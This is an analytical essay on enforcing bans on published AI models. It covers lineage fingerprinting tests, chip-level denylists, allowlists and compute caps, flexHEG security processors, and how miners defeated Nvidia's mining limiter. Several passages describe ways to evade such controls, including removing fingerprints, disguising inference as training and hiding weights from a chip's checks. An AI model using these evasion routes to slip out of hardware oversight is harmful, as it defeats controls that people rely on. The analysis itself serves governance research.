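All of these tests need readable weights or internal values from both models. Anyone can download the published original, but the suspect may be on a private computer or accessible only through a company's website. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a partial solution. Language models memorize text from late in their training better than text from early on, so a developer with a record of the training order can check whether a suspect model assigns higher probability to the later texts. In tests on over 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of such a pattern arising by chance was at most about one in a hundred million in all but six cases. Outsiders usually can't use this method because they don't have the original training order.

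Some tests also need matching architectures. Thakur and Khoury's test works only if both models have the same number of layers and the same width. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Even a clear match doesn't show which model came first, so an examiner needs release dates or other records.

Distilled models with fresh weights count as unrelated to their teachers, but some models called "distilled" start from another model's weights. He et al. tested one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training an existing Qwen model on answers from its larger model, R1. It scored 0.98 against a Qwen model. A denylist based on descent would therefore catch it if the list contained that Qwen model, but not if it contained only R1, the source of its new abilities.

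Researchers also disagree about how close a relationship should count. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, distinguish models that share a base from models in the same series, such as the 3-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5. Models in a series come from the same developer and similar training, but one need not descend from another. They tried older weight tests on over 110 pairs of models. The tests detected shared bases well but could not reliably distinguish models in the same series from unrelated models. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, compare which groups of units become active together, and they treat the 3-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight Qwen models as one family. A ban on a model "and its relatives" would therefore cover different models depending on the test.

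Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a lineage tool can make. They describe a July 2025 dispute in which an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. The correlation was hard to interpret until people could compare it with the scores of unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

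Their own tool chose the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and produced no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs. That is reassuring for a single dispute, where an expert can recheck the evidence. But 107 pairs without a mistake would not be very surprising even if the true error rate were almost 3%. At that rate, an automatic scan of the about 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face would wrongly flag around 80,000 of them. Zhu and colleagues' first test is much safer for such a scan, because a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰ rules out coincidence even among millions of models, provided the test's assumptions about training hold.

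Researchers have also developed attacks to remove fingerprints, and some have defeated tests once considered robust. So although a match is strong evidence that one model descends from another, the lack of a match is weaker evidence that they are independent.

Even a perfect test of whether one model's weights descend from another's would not measure how dangerous a model is. Suppose a government banned a model because it was good at cyberattacks. The test would still flag a hospital's version fine-tuned to summarise patient records, even if it had lost that ability. It would miss a distilled model that had learned how to attack networks from the banned model's outputs.

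### Recognising a re-encoded film

Video websites have faced a similar problem for years. Recompressing a film or saving it in another format changes the file's hash, but viewers see the same film. YouTube's Content ID system therefore compares uploads with reference copies from rights holders, using features of the picture and sound that survive ordinary compression. The system finds huge numbers of copies this way, while exact matching would be almost useless.

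Weights are harder to recognise than films in one respect. A pirate can crop or distort a film to avoid a match, but only as much as viewers will tolerate. Nobody looks at the numbers in a weights file, so their order can change completely without making the model any worse.

A model's billions of weights all trace back to one random initialization, and retraining the model on hundreds of billions of tokens doesn't erase that connection. Distillation can produce a student model that behaves like the original without reusing any of its weights, so a lineage test misses it.

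YouTube also has the upload and the reference copy on its own servers, and people can dispute its decisions. Similarly, an expert investigating a suspected copy of a model can have both files, run several tests and take time to check the result. Someone who loads an altered model on a home computer doesn't submit it to anyone for examination, and whether a chip could examine it is a separate question.

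Premise (4) is therefore right about exact matching. Even a routine format conversion changes a file's hash, so a list of hashes will miss ordinary copies as well as deliberately disguised ones. But the premise is too strong about recognition in general, because an expert with both sets of weights can often establish that one descends from the other, even after fine-tuning, quantization, pruning or merging. A more accurate premise would be that exact matching can't recognise an altered model and tests of descent can't recognise a distilled one.

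## What a chip can be made to refuse

Premise (5) is that limits on machines fail because any general-purpose processor can do the arithmetic. A limit could succeed only if some chips could enforce a block and people who wanted the model couldn't get other chips, such as older or foreign ones, to run it. Whether a chip can enforce a block is an engineering question that depends largely on what information reaches the chip.

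### What the processor receives

A program such as llama.cpp runs on the computer's central processor and reads the model's file there. It then copies the weights into the GPU's memory and sends the GPU a series of short programs called kernels. Each kernel performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables, on the numbers at certain memory addresses. The GPU doesn't need to receive the file's name or header.

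The tables are too large to multiply at once, so kernels work on small blocks. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated kernels that compute a 128 × 128 block of results by adding up the products from 32 inputs at a time. Suppose a prompt is 128 tokens long and a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The layer's results then fill 32 blocks, and each block takes 128 steps. In each step, one part of the chip multiplies some of the inputs by 4,096 of the layer's 16.8 million weights. A large model repeats this for hundreds of tables.

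These instructions contain no information about which model the numbers belong to, who trained it or why someone is running it. A hospital summarising patient records and a criminal looking for weaknesses in the hospital's network may send their chips the same kernels and weights. Only the prompts differ, and they also arrive as numbers. Judging a prompt's purpose would take another model to interpret it. Ma and Forzani mention the possibility of classifying a model's behaviour on the chip itself, but say this relies on advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models.

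The weights do pass through the chip in readable form, however, so a chip designed to recognise a model would have the data it needs. The designer would still have to add circuits or software to collect the blocks of weights and compare them with a reference.

### What power use reveals

Several research groups have tried to work out what a GPU is doing without reading any weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that uses measurements GPUs already report, such as power and memory use. After training on data from nine GPUs, it identified new, undisguised workloads on those GPUs with 100% accuracy. It was less accurate on unfamiliar GPUs and on disguised workloads. In one later round, the attacker knew how the classifier worked, and the researchers responded by proposing additional measurements and more examples.

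*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that an inspector can observe only a signal from the power supply. Its classifier labels the work as AI training, AI inference or non-AI. The researchers tested it on four kinds of disguised training and added a rule that relabels some apparent inference as training. They set the rule's threshold so that it relabeled none of the genuine inference they had recorded.

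With these methods, a chip's operator or an inspector can detect that a machine is running a language model, but blocking a specific model also requires identifying it. *Energon* (2025) came closer by using a GPU's power and temperature to identify a model's family, with an average accuracy of over 89%. It also classified the models' architectural settings with 100% accuracy, and it didn't need administrator access to the computer.

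But a model and its fine-tuned copies have the same architecture. They do the same number of multiplications on tables of the same size, so their power use should look almost the same. A rule based on such measurements could perhaps block every model with Llama's architecture, including the hospital's and thousands of other harmless ones.

### A list of forbidden models

A denylist needs more information than any other rule. The chip or its driver (the software that lets other programs use the chip) would have to assemble the weights, run a lineage test and compare the result with a list of forbidden models. The calculation is manageable, since Bin Adil and Aamir's lineage tool takes only minutes.

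Making sure that the test gets the whole model is harder. The user's program decides how to arrange the numbers in memory. It may also leave some layers on the central processor or spread them over several GPUs, so that each chip holds only part of the model. The user would therefore control what evidence the test received.

The list would also need updates, since a chip sold in 2027 cannot contain the fingerprint of a model published in 2028. If the chip keeps working with an old list, its owner can avoid new entries by staying offline. If it stops working until it gets a new list, every owner, including those who never run AI, needs regular permission to use the chip.

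A denylist has little effect on most lawful users, because models that aren't on the list run normally. The exceptions are people who use a listed model or its descendants, such as a hospital whose fine-tuned version can no longer be used for attacks, or security researchers who need to study the banned model. Regulators could exempt these users. The chip can't check whether someone is a researcher, but it could check a digital signature on a permit, which would amount to a small allowlist for banned models.

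### A list of approved models

An allowlist needs much less information than a blocklist. An approved body computes a hash of a model's file and signs the hash, and the chip checks the signature with a public key. The signature is valid only for the exact file that was signed, so a disguised copy of a forbidden model won't run, and the chip doesn't have to recognise it.

The same property causes most of the errors. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 and that users were increasingly making their own altered versions. If each review took an hour, approving two million models would take about a thousand people a full year. Automatic tests would be faster, but a model that passed them might still be dangerous.

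Fine-tuning creates a more basic problem, because each training step changes the weights and leaves the chip holding a model that nobody has approved. A run of 1,000 steps produces 1,000 unapproved versions, and the researcher has to run each one to compute the next change. An allowlist that allows fine-tuning would therefore need an exemption for training. But training includes the same calculation as inference, followed by corrections to the weights, and the exemption would give people a reason to disguise inference on an unapproved model as training. The power and telemetry studies mostly covered the reverse case, training disguised as inference.

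A chip also needs a rule for which programs must be signed. GPUs run games, weather simulations and gene sequencing as well as AI, and an unsigned program could be any of these. A manufacturer could require signatures for all programs, as console makers do, but then the GPU would no longer be a general-purpose chip. Otherwise, the chip would have to detect unsigned AI work, and the owner could try to disguise a model as something else.

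*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the related problem of checking whether a GPU is doing the work its operator declared. It divides the record of the chip's electric current into five-second windows and scores each one. One of its detectors learns without examples of model training, disguised work or non-AI work. This approach suits a data centre that runs the same service all day, but a university computer on which forty people try different things every hour has no typical workload to declare.

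### A cap on computation

A cap limits how much or how fast a chip can compute, whichever model it is running. The information it needs is the easiest to get. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, already has counters for arithmetic operations, but they are meant to help programmers find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner.

Choosing a limit is difficult. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition, so a model with eight billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The eight-billion-weight model would have to generate about 625 trillion tokens to reach that number, which would take one machine roughly 200,000 years at 100 tokens a second.

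A cap meant to stop misuse would therefore have to be far lower, and it would then affect ordinary work. Suppose a cyberattack takes 100 million tokens. A hospital that summarises 50,000 patient records at 2,000 tokens each uses the same number, and the chip counts 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in both cases. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) quotes the researcher Puri's warning that lowering thresholds to block attacks by small models "would significantly disrupt many non-nefarious academic and business AI use cases".

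A cap can slow a chip down instead of stopping it. Ma and Forzani propose circuits that restrict a GPU's cache, the fast memory that holds data in current use. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting the cache to one-eighth of its size slowed the reading of prompts by up to 80% but barely affected the writing of answers. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the writing of answers. A cap can therefore target a type of computation. Each mechanism adds fewer than about 10,000 simple storage elements to a chip with billions of transistors.

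An 80% cut in speed makes a task take five times as long, so a two-hour attack would take ten hours, though the attacker could avoid the delay by using five chips. Ma and Forzani value the delay because it gives people time to investigate. That makes sense in a data centre where operators are watching, but on a private computer there may be nobody to investigate. Their circuits also rely on an outside signal that something is wrong, which might come from a trusted authority, and someone still has to decide when to send it.

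Gomes suggests combining a cap with an allowlist. Work verified as being on the list would run at full speed, and everything else would run under the cap. This would restrict researchers less than a strict allowlist, because an unapproved fine-tuned model could still run slowly. An attacker's copy could too. A mild cap would barely hinder the attacker, while a severe one, such as 1% of normal speed, would stretch a researcher's one-hour experiment to more than four days.

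### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

Nvidia has already tried to make GPUs slow down for a calculation it wanted to discourage. In early 2021, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid miners to repeat a fixed calculation, known as a hash, millions of times a second on their computers. Miners were buying so many of Nvidia's gaming graphics cards that gamers couldn't find any at normal prices.

Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced in February 2021 that the driver for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the mining speed by around 50%. Nvidia would sell miners a separate line of cards that couldn't display graphics. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (Smith, 2021) explains that Nvidia had a further commercial reason for the limit. After an earlier mining boom, miners had sold their old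 cards second-hand, and the glut had hurt sales of new ones.

The limiter's first failure was Nvidia's own mistake. The cards accepted only drivers with Nvidia's signature, which should have kept out altered ones. But in March 2021 Nvidia released a driver for software developers that removed the limit in some configurations. Smith (2021) points out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the cards accepted it because the signature was genuine. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, which had no expiry date. Some other checks still worked, and the driver was for Windows, while large mining companies mostly used Linux.

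In May, Nvidia extended the limit to new versions of three faster cards and to a revised RTX 3060. The cards' built-in software now required a recent driver, so owners of the three faster cards couldn't go back to a driver from before the limit. Wuebbling wrote for Nvidia in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the limit applied only to newly made cards, which would carry a label.

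In August 2021 the mining program NBMiner recovered some of the lost speed, restoring up to 70% of full performance. Liu, in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter*, estimated that an RTX 3060 Ti could make 41 million attempts a second with it, compared with about 60 million without the limit. In February 2022 someone advertised a complete unlock, but the tool installed malware, and PC Gamer added a correction to its article *Nvidia's RTX 30-series ethereum mining limiter might've just gone up in smoke*.

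A working unlock for Nvidia's mining limiter arrived in May 2022. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that software from the mining company NiceHash ran an RTX 3080 Ti at its full speed of 117 million attempts a second. Earlier bypasses had reached 85 to 88 million. Some owners of other cards saw no improvement. Two newer cards had a third version of the limiter, and on 19 May TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported that NiceHash had recovered 90% of their speed.

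Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022. A month later, Nvidia removed the hashrate limiter from its driver. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that the release notes didn't mention the change.

The limiter still had some effect. The cards from May 2021 held miners to half speed for about three months and to roughly 70% for nine more. Judging by prices, this mattered to buyers. In August 2021, TechSpot (2021) found limited RTX 3060 Ti cards selling on eBay for around $850, while unlimited ones cost at least $1,250. The two versions ran games equally well, so buyers almost certainly paid the extra $400 for mining. The following month, TechSpot (2021) judged that the programme had lowered the prices of cards that would otherwise have attracted miners, although mining profits still largely set prices across the market.

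Notebookcheck quotes the mining platform NiceHash as saying that the limit "did not discourage miners at all". NiceHash had an interest in saying so, and its claim is hard to reconcile with the prices. Miners may well have bought limited cards anyway when they could get nothing else. By early 2022 they had little choice, since NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* states that nearly all the desktop cards it was shipping from that generation had the limiter.

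### From one algorithm to one model among many

Ethereum mining was easy for Nvidia's engineers to target because it consisted almost entirely of fetching data from random places in memory. Smith calls this a "very distinct workload", and he never saw the limiter slow anything else. A banned model and a permitted one with the same architecture differ only in their weights. Running them involves the same operations, so a limiter that looks for a pattern of activity would slow both.

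Miners also had to run Ethereum's algorithm exactly, because the network would have rejected the wrong answers a modified version produced. So Nvidia could rely on the computation staying the same, and miners had to attack the limiter itself. The user of a model can either attack the limiter or change the computation, because a quantized or fine-tuned model is still useful.

Even with a fixed algorithm, miners could avoid the limiter by switching coins. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) notes that the limiter slowed a few coins similar to Ethereum, but people could mine others at full speed. Someone who wants to attack a network could likewise switch to a model that isn't on the list, if it is good enough.

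The limiter also needed to achieve less than a block on a dangerous model does. A miner buys a card to make money, so halving its speed roughly halves its income and may make the purchase pointless. Nvidia could succeed by deterring only some miners. A block on a dangerous model has to work against nearly everyone who intends to misuse it, and a person planning a cyberattack may not mind waiting twice as long.

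Gamers didn't object to the limit, because they lost nothing by it and it may have made their cards cheaper. Biddle and colleagues had expected buyers to avoid restricted devices, and this was an exception. A block on models probably wouldn't be another, since many people now buy GPUs to run models of their choice.

The comparison understates how hard a chip restriction could be to remove. Nvidia had to add its limiter quickly to finished products, through drivers and the cards' built-in software. A company that planned a restriction from the start could build more of it into the circuits, where a mistake like the March 2021 driver would be less likely to disable it. However, this would not help the chip distinguish a banned model from similar harmless ones.

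### Chips that load only certified models

The 2026 proposal that GPUs load only certified models would create an allowlist. The proposal compares the certificates to those that websites use for encrypted connections. Browsers warn users when a website has no valid certificate, so nearly all websites get one.

A safety check in a GPU would differ from a browser's certificate check in two ways. A website's certificate shows that an encryption key belongs to a particular web address, not that the website is honest, and fraudulent websites have certificates too. Certifying a model as safe would require judging its safety, which the author concedes nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The browser's check also protects its user, who can usually click past the warning, whereas the GPU's check would restrict the GPU's owner, who might try to remove it.

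The author suggests a simpler test that would certify only that a model is the developer's original version, on the assumption that developers build in reasonable safeguards. Developers could sign their own releases, so no central authority would have to test the models. But a chip with this rule would approve the wrong models. It would load the original GLM-5.2, which did well in AISI's cyberattack tests, and reject a version that a hospital had fine-tuned to summarise patient records.

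Fine-tuned copies could get certificates in three other ways. A laboratory could test every version, but this would be slow and expensive for a student who makes twenty in an afternoon. The chip could accept any model descended from a certified one, but that would include copies with their safeguards removed. Or people could register their identity and sign their own versions. This would let research continue and help investigators trace a shared model to the person who altered it, but it would not prevent misuse by someone with a stolen or borrowed identity.

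Limiting the rule to the most dangerous models, as the author also suggests, would spare most hobbyists, but a GPU can't measure how dangerous a file is. It could go by the number of weights instead, but it would then miss any small model that had learned the same skills. Otherwise, somebody would have to test the harmless models and certify them as exempt.

The author would put the check in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on its GPUs, because most AI programs for those GPUs depend on it and new GPUs require recent versions. Nvidia could release the check quickly, without new chips. But CUDA runs on a computer the owner controls. Programs like llama.cpp also send it tables of numbers rather than a labelled model file, so they would have to be rewritten to pass on the certificate.

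A check in firmware, the software stored on the card itself, would be harder to replace. According to Ansari, an H100 uses keys built into the chip to verify its firmware's signature at startup. Nvidia could still update the firmware to fix a mistake. But as with confidential computing, the H100's protections don't cover physical attacks.

Rules built into a chip's circuits are the hardest to tamper with and the slowest to change. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that hardware typically takes years to design and make, and that new AI chips take even longer to replace older ones. Nobody could add a model to a list built into the circuits, so the circuits could hold only the fixed parts of the system, such as the public key and the logic that checks signatures. Rules that change would have to come from signed updates.

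### A second processor to enforce the rules

Some proposals take this approach further by adding a small security processor to each AI chip. The best known is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) credits the original idea to David Dalrymple, known as davidad.

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* describes a design in which all instructions would have to pass through a security processor before they reached the main chip. Several governments could agree on the rules and jointly sign updates to them. If someone tried to open the chip's sealed case, the case would detect the attempt and permanently disable the chip, possibly with nanothermite, a material that burns extremely hot. These defences would need their own power supply, so that unplugging the chip didn't switch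 them off.

Most of the rules in the memo concern training, such as limits on the number of operations or the size of the dataset. Two would affect inference. Chips could require a current licence for any computation within a certain size range. Developers could also encrypt weights so that only approved devices could use them, but that doesn't help once readable weights are public. Another goal in the memo is to verify whether a computation uses a certain model architecture, but many harmless models have the same architecture as dangerous ones. The memo proposes no test for recognising a particular model, so a denylist on this hardware would still need such a test.

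Such a processor would still remove one obstacle to a denylist. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as monitoring every instruction and data transfer, so the user's program could no longer hide the weights on that chip from a lineage test. Routing everything through a second processor might slow the main one, and Ansari found no published work on how much.

The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026 Ansari reported that nobody had yet built the design or tested it against physical attacks. According to Ansari, its proponents now think that fully automatic checking on the device is unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty.

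Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated each on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development (R&D), or speculative. Eight of them are relevant to running a published model. The ratings are one author's judgement of published work, so secret projects may be further along. The last column shows how each mechanism would apply to a model that is already public.

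| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Use against a published model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying workloads | Deployable if the operator cooperates; near-term against evasion | Can detect inference, but not which copy of a model is running |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | Could support a cap |
| Attesting workloads in a protected region | Requires R&D at the necessary standard | Lets a willing owner prove what ran |
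| FlexHEG records of what a chip did | Requires R&D | Could support any of the three rules, but a denylist also needs a lineage test |
| Remote attestation with renewable licences | Near-term on existing commercial systems; requires R&D against strong attackers | Could support an allowlist |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D | Stop all work when a licence expires, not only one model |
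| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Could punish misuse that somebody has discovered |
| Licensing computation | Deployable as a reporting duty; requires R&D if chips enforce it | Could support a cap, mainly on very large jobs |

The mechanisms that need no new technology only observe or report, while those that could stop a computation on an unwilling owner's machine still require R&D. Ansari also finds that the literature contains almost no proposals for governing inference, because most authors assume that training is what creates dangerous abilities. That assumption suits a government trying to stop someone from building a new model, but it is of little use to one worried about a model that anyone can already download.

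Ansari describes a built-in off-switch, designed by the researcher Petrie, that spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across a chip. Each block controls some essential circuits and stops them when its allowance of computation runs out, unless it receives a new signed licence. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects the real figure would be higher, because protection against attacks that read secrets from power use or disturb the voltage also takes up space.

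How strong these defences need to be depends on the attacker. Ansari distinguishes companies that want to avoid paperwork, well-funded groups outside government, and states. Companies would mostly look for flaws in the software. Well-funded groups could buy equipment to attack individual chips. States could take a chip apart in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive. Ansari therefore argues that hardware has to make cheating cost more than compliance for the first two groups and leave evidence when a state cheats, but doesn't have to be tamper-proof.

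This standard makes sense for training a leading model, which takes thousands of chips. It works less well for a published model that runs on one server or even a laptop, because an attacker needs to defeat the protection on only one or a few chips. Evidence of tampering would also come too late if inspectors found it only after a cyberattack.

Development would take 18 months to four years, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and it would take another four years for enough people to have the new chips. If work began in 2026, enforcement would become widespread between about 2031 and 2034. Open models closely follow closed ones at cyberattacks, so developers could publish many more capable models before then.

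Chips can enforce some limits, so premise (5) is too strong if it means that none can. Consoles already enforce an allowlist, and Nvidia's mining limiter partly worked for a year. But a chip can check a signature or count operations much more easily than it can recognise a model, and neither check distinguishes an attacker from a researcher with an unapproved copy. A government that relied on these simpler rules would have to restrict a lot of lawful work and still get the rules onto enough of the machines that can run the model.

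## Which machines a block would have to cover

Premise (5) also implies that a person whose chip blocks a model can run it on another machine. Running a model takes little more than multiplication and addition, so almost any computer with enough storage could run any published model, though an old office computer might take days to write a page. A block only has to cover machines that run a model fast enough to be useful, and the number of those machines depends mainly on the model's size.

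### Memory and reading speed

A machine needs room for the weights. Their size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A trillion weights take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits.

Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, is this size. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes it as the most capable open model when the analysis was written. Open models have since grown. According to the investor Tunguz, Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July with 2.8 trillion weights.

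The table compares these two with smaller models. Nvidia's H100, the GPU in the last column, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and servers usually hold eight H100s.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Llama model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A laptop |
| Mid-sized Qwen 3.5 model | 35 billion | 70 GB | 17.5 GB | A desktop with one large gaming GPU |
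| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 500 GB | A server with eight H100s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | Three such servers |

Speed depends on how fast the machine can read its memory. To write each token, the processor has to read all the weights it uses for that token, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The ceiling is therefore

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

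where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read per second.

Most of the largest models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. Intelligibberish (2026), an anonymous blog, gives the example of a trillion-weight model that uses 32 billion per token. At 4 bits per weight, that means reading 16 gigabytes per token. A machine that reads 800 gigabytes a second could write at most 50 tokens a second, and one that reads 80 gigabytes a second could write at most 5. The unused weights still have to be in memory, because the next token may need them.

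Both speeds correspond to real machines. Apple's Mac Studio desktop reads about 800 gigabytes a second, and the largest 2025 version, which cost around $10,000, had 512 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold Kimi K2.6's weights. A server processor from about 2016 reads nearly 80 gigabytes a second and can have more than enough memory for them.

Actual speeds are lower than these ceilings. Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 test runs of an earlier Kimi model on Nvidia GPUs and found that the systems achieved about 30% of their peak bandwidth. At that rate, the two machines would generate 15 and 1.5 tokens a second. A single desktop might be somewhat faster, because part of the loss comes from exchanging data between GPUs. Epoch AI assumes that users of a commercial service expect at least 35 tokens a second.

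A computer with too little memory to hold the weights can read them from its disk as needed. If the disk reads 5 gigabytes a second, each token takes 3.2 seconds and a 1,000-token answer takes 53 minutes. That may be tolerable for a single question but is too slow for a long task.

Slow hardware hinders a patient attacker less than it hinders most lawful users. Someone waiting for an answer will notice the difference between 35 tokens a second and 15, but someone who leaves an attack running over a weekend may not care. Suppose again that a cyberattack takes 100 million tokens, most of which the model reads rather than writes. Epoch AI models some agent work as 25 tokens of input for each token of output, which would leave about 4 million tokens to write. That would take about three days at 15 tokens a second and a month at 1.5, plus the time to process the input.

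Data centres have a much larger advantage when they serve many users at once, because one reading of the weights can help produce a token for each user. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs running a model like Kimi K2.6 could generate 400,000 tokens a second. An attacker would need something like this to target thousands of companies at once, but not to target a single victim.

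### Few makers and few owners

Playing a film is far less demanding than running a large model. A two-hour film might be a 5-gigabyte file, which the player reads once at about 0.7 megabytes a second. A machine running the trillion-weight model in the example reads more than three times that much data for every token. Even a cheap phone can play any film, so studios have had to deal with hundreds of manufacturers and nearly every personal computer.

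The machines that run the largest models well are expensive. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the price of an AI chip in the tens of thousands of dollars. The price of an H100 in Epoch AI's sales data is $25,000, so eight cost $200,000, not counting the rest of the server.

Few companies design these chips. Nvidia accounted for 65.5% of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei supplied the rest. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

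A government could therefore reach most of the world's AI computing power through a handful of companies. The studios never had a target this narrow. Premise (5) doesn't account for this because it is only about whether a processor can do the arithmetic.

### Small models that catch up

A person who wants to misuse AI needs an ability rather than a particular model, and small models keep gaining abilities that only large ones used to have. Epoch AI measured how long this takes, using data up to August 2025. It started with Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory that cost under $2,500. Epoch AI calculated that the card can hold about 40 billion weights at 4 bits each, after setting aside memory for the text the model is processing and for other software.

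It then compared the best open models below that limit with the best models of any size, open or closed. The small models trailed by 6 to 12 months on average, depending on the benchmark. Developers may tune small models more closely to popular tests, so the lag in real work could be longer.

It could also be longer for tasks that involve a lot of text. The 40-billion limit assumes about 8,000 tokens of text, which take up 6.6 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). Epoch AI estimates that with answers of 20,000 tokens, the text would need 15 gibibytes, leaving room for only about 25 billion weights. An agent that attacks a network may have to keep track of at least that much text.

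More recent scores suggest a similar lag. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the 35-billion-weight Qwen model released in February 2026 scored 144.9. According to Epoch AI's record of the highest scores, the best model of any kind reached about that level in late March 2025, about 11 months earlier. The Qwen model's score is uncertain, with a likely range of 141 to 151, so the lag could be anywhere from about 6 months to more than 14.

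This model uses only 3 billion weights per token, or 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Ordinary desktop memory, which reads roughly 80 gigabytes a second, would allow up to 53 tokens a second without a GPU. Even at 30% of that speed, the model would generate 16 tokens a second. So by early 2026, an ordinary desktop could run a model roughly as capable as the best one available a year earlier, and a check built into GPUs would have had no effect there.

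Models that run on phones are further behind. Tunguz reports that one of them, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o 23 months later. The comparison uses only one coding test, so it is weak evidence about harder tasks.

The blog Intelligibberish draws a more reassuring conclusion from three weeks of releases in spring 2026, arguing that the gap between the largest open models and those a desktop can run is widening. The biggest improvements in those weeks all came in models too large for a gaming card. This may be consistent with Epoch AI's estimates, since desktop models can stay a year behind while the difference in ability grows if the best models improve faster than they do. But on one of Epoch AI's measures, user ratings, the small models had been improving faster than the best ones.

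Better algorithms also help people who keep their old hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of the decline comes from cheaper and better chips, and part from models that need less computation for the same result. Quantization can shrink large models further. At 2 bits per weight, Kimi K2.6 would take up 250 gigabytes and its speed ceiling would double, though it would lose some accuracy.

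### Chips already in use

A rule for new chips would not cover the chips already sold. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 3.6 million H100s and H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) sold by the end of 2024. That would be enough for 450,000 servers of eight chips, each with enough memory for Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing power tripled in 2025. These figures cover only dedicated AI chips, so they exclude the gaming cards and ordinary processors that can run smaller models.

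The chips also last a long time. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, many of those sold in 2023 or earlier are likely still in service. The consultancy Omdia (2026) says older GPUs are keeping their value because they run small and midsized models cheaply.

Old chips would quickly become a small share of the total. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that total AI computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same year. If every new chip had a check from tomorrow and growth continued at that rate, unchecked chips would hold 38% of the world's AI computing power after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. That would help a government trying to limit how much misuse can happen at once, but it would do much less to stop an attacker who needs only one server, because the old servers would remain usable until they wore out.

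The check would take years to develop, and manufacturers would keep selling chips without it in the meantime. If the total computing power of these unchecked chips grew 2.6-fold a year, it would be nearly seven times as large after two years.

### Processors and makers outside the rule

A government could define the covered machines by their memory and reading speed rather than by type of chip. A limit low enough to stop Kimi K2.6 would include the largest Mac Studio and many servers that companies bought to run databases. Apple and the makers of those servers would have to add checks, although AI may be a small part of what their customers do. A limit low enough to stop the 35-billion-weight Qwen model would include ordinary desktops and cover nearly as many machines as DRM does.

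Chip makers in other countries would also have to take part. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's share of the shipments Voronoi counts was only about 3%. Its data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing power of the world's largest.

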